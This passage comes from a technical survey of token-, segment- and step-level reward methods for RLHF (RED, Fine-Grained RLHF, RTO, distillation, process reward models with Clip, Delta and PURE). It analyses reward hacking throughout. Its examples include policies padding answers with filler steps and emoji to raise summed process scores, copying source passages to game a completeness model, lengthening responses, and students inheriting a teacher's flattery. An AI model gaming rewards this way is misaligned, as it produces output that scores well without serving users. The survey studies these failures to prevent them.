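Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the reward model's scores for partial responses instead of its attention. They apply its existing output layer at every position in the text, with no further training, and reward each token by the change in score:

$$\tilde r_t = r(x,y_{\le t}) - r(x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose the proxy gives the riddle alone a score of 0.10 and then scores the answer as it grows.

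| | It | is | a | tornado | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score so far | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Token reward | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.70 | +0.05 |

The rewards sum to 0.80, which is the final score minus the prompt's score. RED thus shifts the return of every response to a prompt by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. RED can also give tokens negative rewards, which ABC does only when the whole response scores below zero.

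Unlike ABC, RED is potential-based shaping. The potential of an unfinished response is its score so far, and the potential of a finished response is zero. Adding the change in potential at each token to ordinary RLHF's rewards gives the rewards in the table. "It" receives −0.05 whatever the policy writes next, so RED avoids ABC's problem of earlier rewards depending on the ending.

RED would make no difference with a perfect critic, because the value of each partial response would fall by its potential and every advantage would stay the same. RED can therefore help only while the critic is inaccurate, much as it would help to use the reward model's partial scores as the critic's starting estimates.

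Li and colleagues tested RED on questions from the Nectar dataset and on Reddit summaries. The table shows each policy's final proxy reward with PPO and its net win rate against the supervised fine-tuned model (the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost), as judged by GPT-4.

| Task and policy | Proxy reward, PPO | Proxy reward, RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
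|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.455 | 3.475 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA3 | 3.965 | 5.625 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | 4.504 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3 | 1.883 | 1.986 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | 1.668 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

RED raised the proxy reward in all six settings, but its margin in GPT-4's judgments rose clearly in only three and hardly moved in the others. The LLaMA3 result on questions is consistent with early reward hacking, because the proxy reward rose a lot while judged quality barely improved. This is weak evidence, though. The percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons each, and at that size even a 15-point difference in the margin could be chance.

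In the same experiments, ABC did worse than ordinary PPO on questions. Its proxy reward was −0.428 against PPO's 1.455 with LLaMA, and 2.482 against 3.965 with LLaMA3, where it ended slightly below the starting model. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights do not reflect what each token contributes to the score. In a supporting example from the SCAR paper, ABC gave a large share of the credit for a film review to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words.

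Random errors in the shares seem to matter less. Li and colleagues added noise to each token's reward that was as large as the normal variation within a response, then corrected the last reward to keep the return the same. RED still beat ordinary RLHF. The test does not show that any redistribution will work, because independent noise averages out over many responses but a consistent preference for full stops does not.

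### Are partial responses in the reliable region?

RED depends on scores for text that stops mid-sentence, but preference data contain finished responses, and the Bradley-Terry loss trains the output layer only at the end of a response. The score for a fragment such as "It is a" is therefore an extrapolation, even when the finished response is ordinary.

SCAR, the method of Cao and colleagues, divides the score using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each part of a response adds to the score over every order in which the parts could be put together. Suppose a response has two parts that score 0.2 and 0.5 alone and 0.9 together. The first part adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is 0.3. The second part's share is likewise 0.6. The shares always sum to the full score. To score one part without the others, SCAR fills the gaps with blank spaces,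 so the reward model has to score incomplete text. Cao and colleagues list the assumption that it can do this among their method's limitations. They say that SCAR would ideally let the policy write the missing parts and average the resulting scores.

Errors in partial scores cannot create a new optimum under RED, because they cancel. If the proxy overrates "It is a" by 0.5, the token "a" receives 0.5 too much and the next token receives 0.5 too little. But these errors still slow and misdirect learning. An answer that states a common myth before refuting it may lose reward during the first sentence and regain it in the second. Until the critic learns that the refutation usually follows, PPO may discourage the policy from mentioning the myth.

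ABC avoids partial scores by evaluating only finished responses, but its attention weights aren't trained to measure each token's contribution either. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, proposes a stricter standard, in which a token is replaced with an alternative while the text before it stays fixed, the policy continues from each version, and the average rewards are compared. Zhang treats learned critics and judges as proxies for this quantity unless researchers have calibrated them against such a comparison. Attention weights and partial scores also need to be checked against it.

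### Redistribution without a critic

Methods without a critic, such as GRPO, usually give every token in a response the same advantage. If the software adds up the token rewards to compute that advantage, redistribution has no effect. Methods of this kind therefore redistribute the advantage itself. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives token $t$ the weight

$$w_t = (1-b) + b\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}$$

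where $q_t$ is an estimate of the token's relevance to the reward, $\bar q$ is its average over the response, and $b$ sets how much of the advantage follows relevance. The weights average 1, so each response keeps its total credit.

Keeping a response's total credit fixed is a weaker condition than keeping its return fixed. Reweighting can reverse the update to a token even when each response's weights average 1. Suppose the same token, after the same text, appears in two equally likely responses with advantages of +1.0 and −0.8. With equal weights, training slightly raises the token's probability. If the token's weight is 0.5 in the better response and 1.5 in the worse one, its weighted advantages are +0.5 and −1.2, and training lowers its probability.

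*RREDCoT* (2026) redistributes rewards over segments of a chain of reasoning. Its derivation requires each response to keep its original return, and it warns that several variants of GRPO reshape rewards without meeting such conditions and so change the optimal policy. The argument that redistribution is neutral towards reward hacking does not automatically extend to those variants, because the new optimum could be better or worse than the original.

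### Evidence from judges and held-out reward models

Gao and colleagues measured how gold reward changed with distance from the reference model, but none of these studies does so. Their evidence comes instead from language-model judges and reward models that the researchers kept out of training.

The SCAR results allow a rough check of the proxy against a judge. In dialogue, SCAR raised the average proxy score from 6.93 to 7.31, which corresponds to winning 59% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. A judge preferred SCAR's responses to those of ordinary RLHF 56.3% of the time. For summaries, the score rose from 1.60 to 4.35, which corresponds to winning 94%, but the judge preferred SCAR's summaries only 61.2% of the time. Averages hide the variation between responses, and the judge may use different criteria from the annotators, but the gap suggests that much of the extra proxy reward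 for summaries did not reflect better summaries.

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a gold test by training 9-billion-parameter policies against a 2-billion-parameter reward model and comparing the results using a separate 7-billion-parameter one. Its method divides the score among sentences and then, within limits, among the tokens of each sentence. By the larger model's scores, it won 51.1% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and lost 39.5%. It won 48.7% and lost 43.8% against ABC, and won 45.8% and lost 44.1% against SCAR. These smaller margins suggest that ABC and SCAR also improved on ordinary RLHF, although the paper does not report that comparison directly. The result covers only the final policies, and the two reward models may share errors because they belong to the same family.

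In a single run with a high learning rate, Chen and colleagues saw the KL divergence keep rising under ABC and SCAR while the training reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. This looks like unstable optimisation rather than reward hacking, in which the proxy reward would have risen. They attribute it to noise in very fine-grained credit, which their method reduces by dividing the response into sentences. However, a training step took 21.2 seconds with their method, compared with 13.2 for ABC and 11.7 for ordinary RLHF. They also acknowledge that redistribution cannot correct a biased reward model, and that their method may pass a mistaken preference on to individual sentences and tokens.

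## Learning separate rewards for tokens and segments

Redistribution methods such as Attention Based Credit and RED preserve the reward model's ranking of responses, so a response it overrates still ranks too high. Other methods learn separate rewards for tokens or segments, and these rewards can change a response's return.

### Marking errors where they occur

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, introduced Fine-Grained RLHF. Their main task was to answer questions using supplied passages. Annotators marked three types of error, each at a different length of text:

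- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, for each sub-sentence (a sentence split at commas and semicolons)
- wrong or unverifiable facts, for each sentence
- missing information, for the whole answer

Annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sub-sentence or sentence contained one. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers for ordinary RLHF.

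Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The relevance and factuality models give each piece of text +1 if they predict no error and −1 if they predict one. The completeness model gives the whole answer a score, and its training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs in which one answer omits less than the other. The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[t=T_j^k]\; w_k\,R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

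where $R_k(x,y,j)$ is model $k$'s score for the $j$-th piece of text, $T_j^k$ is the position of that piece's last token, and $w_k$ is the model's weight. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

In one example, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer begins with the false claim that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The false sentence receives a reward of $0.3-0.5=-0.2$ and the correct one receives $0.3+0.5=0.8$. Training can therefore discourage the false sentence and encourage the explanation, whereas a single score for the whole answer would apply equally to both.

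In human evaluations on 200 test questions, Fine-Grained RLHF produced fewer irrelevant passages and factual errors than RLHF with an ordinary preference-based reward model, which had made irrelevance and repetition worse than before training. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. Annotators preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of comparisons and the ordinary RLHF answers in 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that the method reduces the errors it targets is stronger than the evidence that people prefer its answers.

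Wu and colleagues also trained a model to write less toxic text, rewarding each sentence by how much it lowered a toxicity score. These rewards add up to the change in the score over the whole text, so the experiment tested the effect of spreading a single reward across sentences, much like RED. Toxicity was 0.081 with sentence rewards, compared with 0.130 with a single reward at the end. Part of the benefit of fine-grained rewards may therefore come from giving rewards more often, not from adding new information.

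### When reward models compete

Wu and colleagues removed the reward models one at a time to find out what each contributed. The table shows the percentage of sub-sentences the relevance model accepted, the percentage of sentences the factuality model accepted, the average completeness score, and the length of the answers relative to training with all three models.

| Reward models | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Length |
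|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 95% |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 100% |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 176% |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 77% |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 92% |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, which earned a very high completeness score. Without the factuality model, it answered directly, ignored the passages and invented facts. Each reward model was therefore exploitable by itself, and combining it with the others limited the exploitation. The figures come from the reward models used in training, so they show what the policy learned to optimise and may overstate the gains in quality.

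The balance depends on the weights. A true but irrelevant sentence with no commas or semicolons receives $0.5-0.3=0.2$, so adding it increases the policy's reward. A sentence with two irrelevant sub-sentences receives $0.5-0.6=-0.1$. The reward therefore encourages the first kind of padding and discourages the second, although neither helps the reader. When Wu and colleagues raised the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter but also less factual and less complete. No setting improved all three scores, so a developer has to decide how much irrelevant text to accept to get more complete information.

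The reward models also made many errors on held-out answers. The relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. Annotators did not have to check the facts in text they had marked as irrelevant, and the factuality model's training skipped such sentences unless annotators had also marked a factual error in them. The model therefore had little basis for judging whether irrelevant text was false.

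A dense reward gives the policy more scores to exploit. If a reward model overrates a stock phrase by 0.5, repeating the phrase ten times adds 5 to the return, unless another model detects the repetition. A model that scores the whole response can also overrate repetition, but it gives only one score, so its errors do not automatically add up.

### What a preference pair leaves undetermined

Annotating errors requires someone to define the error types for each task. Several groups instead infer rewards for parts of a response from ordinary preference pairs, by changing the Bradley-Terry model so that the difference between two responses depends on the sums of their token rewards:

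$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t r(x,y_{w,\le t})-\sum_t r(x,y_{l,\le t})\Big)$$

Here $r(x,y_{\le t})$ is the reward for token $t$ given the text before it. Sentence rewards of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 have the same sum as 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, so one label cannot distinguish the two assignments. In the PRISM example about the South African president, the label does not show how much credit belongs to the correct name and how much to the advice to check recent sources. Training on many pairs can separate their rewards if each often appears without the other. If polite caveats mostly accompany correct answers, training may assign credit to the caveats.

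Some of this ambiguity is harmless because, as with redistribution, two sets of token rewards have the same optimal policy if they add up to the same total for each response. The ambiguity is harmful when the rewards fit the labelled pairs but add up to the wrong totals for new responses, which is the same extrapolation error that ordinary reward models make.

When an agent uses tools, it can be even harder to determine from a text log which action led to the outcome. Zhang proves that the log may not be enough to determine whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent takes an action only under a condition that the log omits, and every recorded run succeeds. The log is then equally consistent with the action raising or lowering the average success rate.

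### Token rewards from a DPO model

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, obtain token rewards without training a special reward model. They first train a policy $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ on preference pairs with the usual DPO loss, then compare its probabilities with the reference model's:

$$r_t^{\mathrm{dpo}} = \beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

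Suppose the answer to the riddle from the gold and proxy experiment begins with "A". The reference model continues with "sponge" 40% of the time and "tornado" 10% of the time. The DPO model continues with "sponge" 60% of the time and "tornado" 2% of the time. With $\beta_1=0.1$, the reward for "sponge" is $0.1\log 1.5=0.04$ and the reward for "tornado" is $0.1\log 0.2=-0.16$.

The formula comes from the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest average reward, minus the penalty, that any policy can still earn after the text $s$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies

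$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and the text before token $t$. If all the reward arrives at the end, the log-ratio of an earlier token measures how much that token improved the prospects of the response. When the log-ratios are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the response's total reward minus $V^*(x)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt. In the ideal case, the log-ratios therefore only redistribute the existing reward. In practice $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ merely approximates $\pi^*$, and its errors change the return.

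Zhong and colleagues' Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) gives each token this reward, subtracts the usual KL term with a weight $\beta_2$, adds an ordinary reward model's score at the last token, and trains with PPO. They include the final score because it helps to prevent extremely long or short responses. This suggests that a policy could exploit the log-ratios alone by changing the length of its responses. Every token that the DPO model favours adds to the sum, so a longer response can receive more reward.

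The experiments used Llama-3-8B. The table shows win rates judged by language models on AlpacaEval 2, where they are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 19.5% | 15.6% |
| RTO | 27.0% | 21.4% |
| RTO's rewards, paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.7% |
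| RTO's rewards, paid at the last token | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Same return as the reward model, spread by DPO | 27.5% | 19.9% |

Giving all of RTO's rewards at the last token leaves each return unchanged but removes most of the gain, so the density of the signal clearly mattered. In the last row, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the total DPO reward from the final token's reward, which left the reward model's score as the return, and performance hardly changed. They conclude that the DPO model helped mainly by shaping the reward during the response rather than by providing a better total return.

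RTO's success is therefore mostly evidence that redistributing reward across tokens helps, which does not correct the reward model's errors. RTO also matched ordinary PPO with about an eighth of the data, so a training run of the usual length may optimise a flawed reward further than intended, as with ABC.

### Segments and their boundaries

A token is often too small to judge, since it may be only a fragment of a word. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) score short segments instead. They run the supervised fine-tuned model over a response and start a new segment wherever the entropy of the model's next-token prediction exceeds a threshold, commonly 1.75. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. In nats, 1.75 corresponds to an even choice among about six tokens. The middle of a familiar phrase is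 usually predictable, so the phrase tends to stay in one segment.

Their reward model gives each of the $T$ segments a reward $r_i$, and training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the averages:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(e(x,y_w)-e(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad e(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}r_i$$

Before PPO, they normalise each segment's reward according to its position in the response. For a segment that lies a fraction $p$ of the way through, they subtract the mean reward at that position and divide by the standard deviation. They estimate both values with linear functions of $\log p$ fitted to a sample of the preference data. They then split the normalised reward evenly among the segment's tokens.

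Reward model training averages the segment rewards, but PPO maximises their sum. Suppose one response has four segments that each score 1.0 and another has ten that each score 0.8. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher sum, 8 against 4. Normalising the segment rewards can put the first response back ahead. If the typical reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 1, the sums become 1.2 and 1.0. But if the typical reward is 0.5, they become 2.0 and 3.0, and the longer response still has the higher sum. As the policy improves during training, more of its segments are likely to score above the typical reward in the old data, which would strengthen the incentive to write more of them.

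Removing normalisation, or using a single mean and standard deviation for all positions, made responses longer and lowered the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.1% to between 17% and 20%. The next table compares units of reward for Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, again with language models as judges.

| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | Characters per answer |
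|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 18.9% | 14.4% | 25.1% | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 29.1% | 31.3% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.9% | 32.8% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.5% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
| Segment, paid at one token | 26.0% | 34.5% | 39.1% | 2,666 |
| Token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 27.2% | 1,940 |

The segment rewards beat whole-response rewards on all three measures, with answers only slightly longer. The best variant depends on how the judge treats length. Assigning a segment's whole reward to one token, instead of dividing it among the segment's tokens, gave the highest Arena-Hard score and the longest answers, but a lower length-corrected win rate than whole-response rewards. This looks like length exploitation, which raises the Arena-Hard score but not the length-corrected win rate. With Llama-3-8B, the segment method beat token rewards by only 1.3 points after length correction.

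Yin and colleagues also give an example of padding, in which a response about earthquakes repeats its last sentence several times. The segment model gives the repeated sentences consistently low rewards, while the token model still gives high rewards to some of the repeated words. This single example does not show how often the segment model gives padding low rewards. A policy might also exploit the segmentation itself, because producing more unpredictable tokens creates more segments, and each additional segment that scores above the typical reward increases the return.

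When an ordinary reward model scored the segments in a further test, the length-corrected win rate fell to 14.4%, lower than before training, and answers shrank to 691 characters. This supports the concern that ordinary reward models score unfinished text unreliably. It does not directly refute RED, because RED uses changes in the score, while this test seems to have used the scores themselves.

### Token judgements as a regulariser

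Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, give automatic token judgements a smaller role. They ask a language model to rewrite an answer in two ways: one prompt asks for a more helpful, correct, coherent and concise version, and the other for a worse one. They do not use the rewritten text. For each token of the original answer, they compare its probability $p_+$ under the first prompt with its probability $p_-$ under the second:

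$$\hat r_t=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_+}{p_-}\Big)-\frac12=\frac{p_+}{p_++p_-}-\frac12$$

A token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 receives +0.25, and one with the probabilities reversed receives −0.25. T-REG then adds a term to the DPO loss for both answers in each pair:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\sum_t \beta\,\hat r_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The extra term raises the probability of tokens with positive judgements and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets its strength, and the weight $w$ is the probability that the current policy's implied rewards assign to the wrong preference. The token judgements for a pair therefore have little influence once the policy ranks that pair correctly and confidently.

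T-REG beat DPO by up to 3.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.4 on Arena-Hard, in tests with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Training uses a fixed set of responses, so the policy cannot find new text that the token judgements overrate, as it could with PPO. The prompts also add information that the preference labels may lack. For example, if annotators favoured padded answers, the request for concise text works against that preference. However, if the language model treats a common myth as true, the judgements will probably favour the tokens that state it.

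### A teacher's probabilities as the reward

On-policy distillation, which attracted growing interest in 2025 and 2026, replaces learned judgements with the probabilities of another language model, the teacher. The student writes a response, and the software runs the teacher over it and rewards each token with

$$r_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi$ the student. The average sum of these rewards is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)$. Ordinary distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote, whereas here the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. RTO is closely related. If $\beta_1=\beta_2$, the reference model cancels from its token rewards, and what remains is distillation with the DPO model as the teacher, plus the final score.

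Zhong and colleagues give a theoretical reason why rewarding each token is efficient. They use a strong model's log-probabilities as the reward and count how many responses a learner must try to find the best one. In one case, there are two possible tokens, each response has ten tokens, and the strong model gives the best response a probability of at least one half. A learner that receives scores only for whole responses may have to try all 1,024. With a score for each token, it needs at most four attempts, because it can rule out every way of finishing a partial response once that partial response's probability drops below one half. The comparison exaggerates the practical gap, because a neural network can generalise from one response to similar ones.

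The claim that this distillation signal cannot be hacked relies on KL divergence never being negative. The average return is therefore at most zero, and only a policy identical to the teacher reaches zero. By contrast, a policy trained with a reward model may find strange text that scores higher than any good answer.

That argument depends on the exact form of the reward. If the reward is the teacher's log-probability alone, the best policy always writes the teacher's most likely response. A short refusal with a log-probability of −3 would score higher than a good answer of several hundred tokens with a log-probability of −90. Similarly, if $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$ in RTO, the optimal policy for the token rewards exaggerates the DPO model's changes to the reference model. With $\beta_1=3\beta_2$, a response that the DPO model makes 10 times as likely as the reference model does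 becomes 1,000 times as likely, before normalisation. Zhong and colleagues recommend a small $\beta_1$ so that the DPO reward does not dominate.

Even with the correct formula, a student that cannot match the teacher may get the highest return by writing bad text. Suppose a small student imitates the teacher's 500-token answers with an average error of 0.05 nats per token, or 25 nats in total. It could instead always start a repetitive loop that the teacher starts once in 1,000 responses. Starting the loop adds 6.9 nats. The teacher may then give each repeated token a probability of 0.999, so the remaining tokens add only about 0.5 nats. The total is about 7.4 nats, which gives the loop a much higher return than imitating the teacher's answers. A good starting point may keep a student away from such loops, but this hypothetical example shows that the guarantee covers only the exact optimum.

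A student that matches its teacher perfectly also copies the teacher's faults. If the teacher flatters users because it learned to exploit a reward model, a student that stops flattering them loses reward for differing from the teacher. Distillation removes the incentive to find new exploits, but it rewards the exploits the teacher has already learned. It also requires a good teacher, so developers of the strongest models still need some other reward to train the teacher.

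## Process reward models that score each reasoning step

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step in a chain of reasoning, usually by estimating whether the step is correct. Unlike reward redistribution, which adds no new optimum, a PRM adds new training signal. This signal can correct a misleading final reward, but the policy can also exploit it. Most of the evidence on PRMs comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

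### Right answers from bad reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A program that checks only the final answer gives this the same reward as dividing the top and bottom by 16. Training then makes crossing out digits more likely, although this gives the wrong answer for most other fractions. More generally, Wang and colleagues note that an answer checker cannot distinguish a policy that reasons rigorously from one that guesses and invents a justification.

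A PRM should give the crossing-out a low score even though the answer is right, and give some credit to a solution that reasons well for nine steps and makes a mistake in the tenth. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues studied feedback on steps and on final answers for math word problems. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people mark whether individual steps were correct and built PRM800K, a dataset often used in later projects.

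### Labels from people and from rollouts

To train a PRM, developers first need a rule for dividing a solution into steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, start a new step at each blank line. The model reads the question and the solution up to the end of step $k$, and outputs a probability $p_k$ that the step is correct. With a label $z_k$ of 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, training minimises

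$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[z_k\log p_k+(1-z_k)\log(1-p_k)\big]$$

Cheng and colleagues replaced the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter math model, trained only the new layer on PRM800K, and then fine-tuned the whole model. Their PRM averaged an F1 score of 57.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. The previous best was 56.5, so even a leading PRM made many mistakes.

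Human labels are expensive, so other groups estimate them from rollouts, a method introduced by the Math-Shepherd project. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model complete each partial solution eight times, and labelled its last step correct if at least one completion reached the right answer.

This rule can mislabel steps in both directions. Suppose the language model recovers from a certain mistake 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is $1-0.9^8$, so the mistake gets a "correct" label 57% of the time. If the problem is so hard that only 10% of completions succeed after a correct step, that step gets an "incorrect" label 43% of the time.

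Neither source of labels gives a clear reason to reject a harmless but useless step, because the step contains no error for an annotator to mark and barely changes the chance that a rollout succeeds.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that a PRM can serve as either a reward model or a value model. A rollout label reflects how likely the whole solution so far is to succeed, so a PRM trained on such labels resembles the value function in PPO. Summing its scores across steps counts the same chance of success repeatedly.

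### Ranking finished answers

PRMs first proved useful for choosing among finished solutions, without changing the policy. A language model writes many solutions to a problem, the PRM scores every step, and the software picks the solution with the best overall score. A solution's overall score is commonly its lowest step score.

Cheng and colleagues tested their PRM by having it choose among 1,024 answers that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for each question. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a single answer was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the PRM's choice 62.6%. In this test the PRM only ranks solutions that the model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning can keep moving the policy towards whatever the PRM overrates.

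The benefit of ranking may also shrink as the policy improves. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that separate PRMs gave little or no help in ranking answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. The PRMs sometimes did worse than a majority vote. Letting each model judge its own solutions worked better, but on one competition problem DeepSeek-R1 marked 39 of 64 solutions as correct when only 10 of those 39 were.

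### How filler raises the sum

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of the rewards. Suppose a correct solution has three steps and the PRM gives each a score of 0.9, for a total of 2.7. The policy could add five harmless steps, such as "Let us consider the problem carefully." If these also score 0.9, the total rises to 7.2, although the solution is no better.

A reward for the correct answer may not outweigh this incentive. Gao, Xu and colleagues weighted a correct answer at 5 and each process score at 1. With those weights, the three-step solution earns 7.7, while nine filler steps with no answer earn 8.1.

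They observed this hacking when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems with PPO. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote short steps such as "Establish formula.", which scored 0.96 even though the model gave no formula. It then wrote single words and an emoji. The PRM scored some of these between 0.12 and 0.20, but even a low positive score increases the sum. The return for the whole response was 146.42.

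Gao, Xu and colleagues also inserted repetitions into existing solutions to test two common remedies, penalising each step and dividing the rewards by the number of steps. Both could still favour repetition. Division fails if the added steps score above the average of the real steps. For example, if the real steps score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, their average is 0.80, and adding five steps that score 0.95 raises it to 0.89.

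### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two repairs that limit the return. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and sets any positive result to zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}}=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0)$$

No step can now earn a positive reward. With $\eta=0.95$, each step that scores 0.9 receives −0.05, so the three-step solution earns −0.15 and the padded one −0.40. A step that scores 0.2 receives −0.75. If $\eta$ is 0.9 or lower, steps that score 0.9 receive zero and the filler does not change the total.

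The second repair, Delta, rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score and the last step receives nothing, because the reward for a correct answer already covers it:

$$r_k^{\text{delta}}=\begin{cases}r_k-r_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ r_{K-1} & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K\end{cases}$$

For the three-step solution, the rewards are 0, 0.9 and 0. With five filler steps, they are six zeros, then 0.9, then 0. Both add up to 0.9, because the intermediate scores cancel and only the first step's score remains.

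However, PPO credits a step with the rewards from that step onward. Under Delta, these sum to the step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer. A filler step that scores 0.9 therefore gets more credit than a necessary but difficult step that scores 0.7, if the final answer is right in both cases. Delta removes the reward for accumulating steps, but it can still favour steps that look safe over steps that make progress.

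The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH after training. "Greedy" means the model always chose its most likely next token, and "sampled" means it drew tokens at random from its distribution.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With raw process scores, first epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| With Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
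| With Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but together they improved accuracy little over the reward for correct answers alone. They raised greedy accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points in five of six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and lowered it by 0.4 points in the sixth. Sampled accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points. All of these runs also used verified answers, so they do not show whether Clip and Delta would work without them.

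### Why DeepSeek-R1 avoided process rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek chose to do without process rewards when it trained its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too slow to collect at scale.
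- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training pipeline.

For mathematics, code and logic, the company instead used rules that checked the answer and the format. For these tasks it also avoided learned reward models that score only the final answer, because it had seen policies hack both these and PRMs in large training runs. It acknowledged that PRMs are good at ranking answers, but judged their benefits in training too small to justify the extra computation. It cautioned that its failure with PRMs does not show that they cannot work.

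### PURE and the lowest step score

Cheng and colleagues attribute much of the hacking to a mismatch between ranking and training. Developers often rank a solution by its lowest step score but train the policy to maximise the sum. Their method, PURE, maximises the lowest score in training too. If $w$ is the lowest-scoring step, the return from step $t$ onward is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_1,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

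Their PRM can give incorrect steps negative scores. Suppose it scores a solution's three steps 0.9, −0.6 and 0.8. With sums, the returns are 1.1, 0.2 and 0.8, so even the incorrect step has a positive return. With the minimum, they are −0.6, −0.6 and 0, so training discourages the incorrect step and whatever led to it, and does not credit the steps that follow. The correct first step also gets a negative return, as it would if the software checked only the final answer.

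The change takes one line of code. Before computing returns, the software multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

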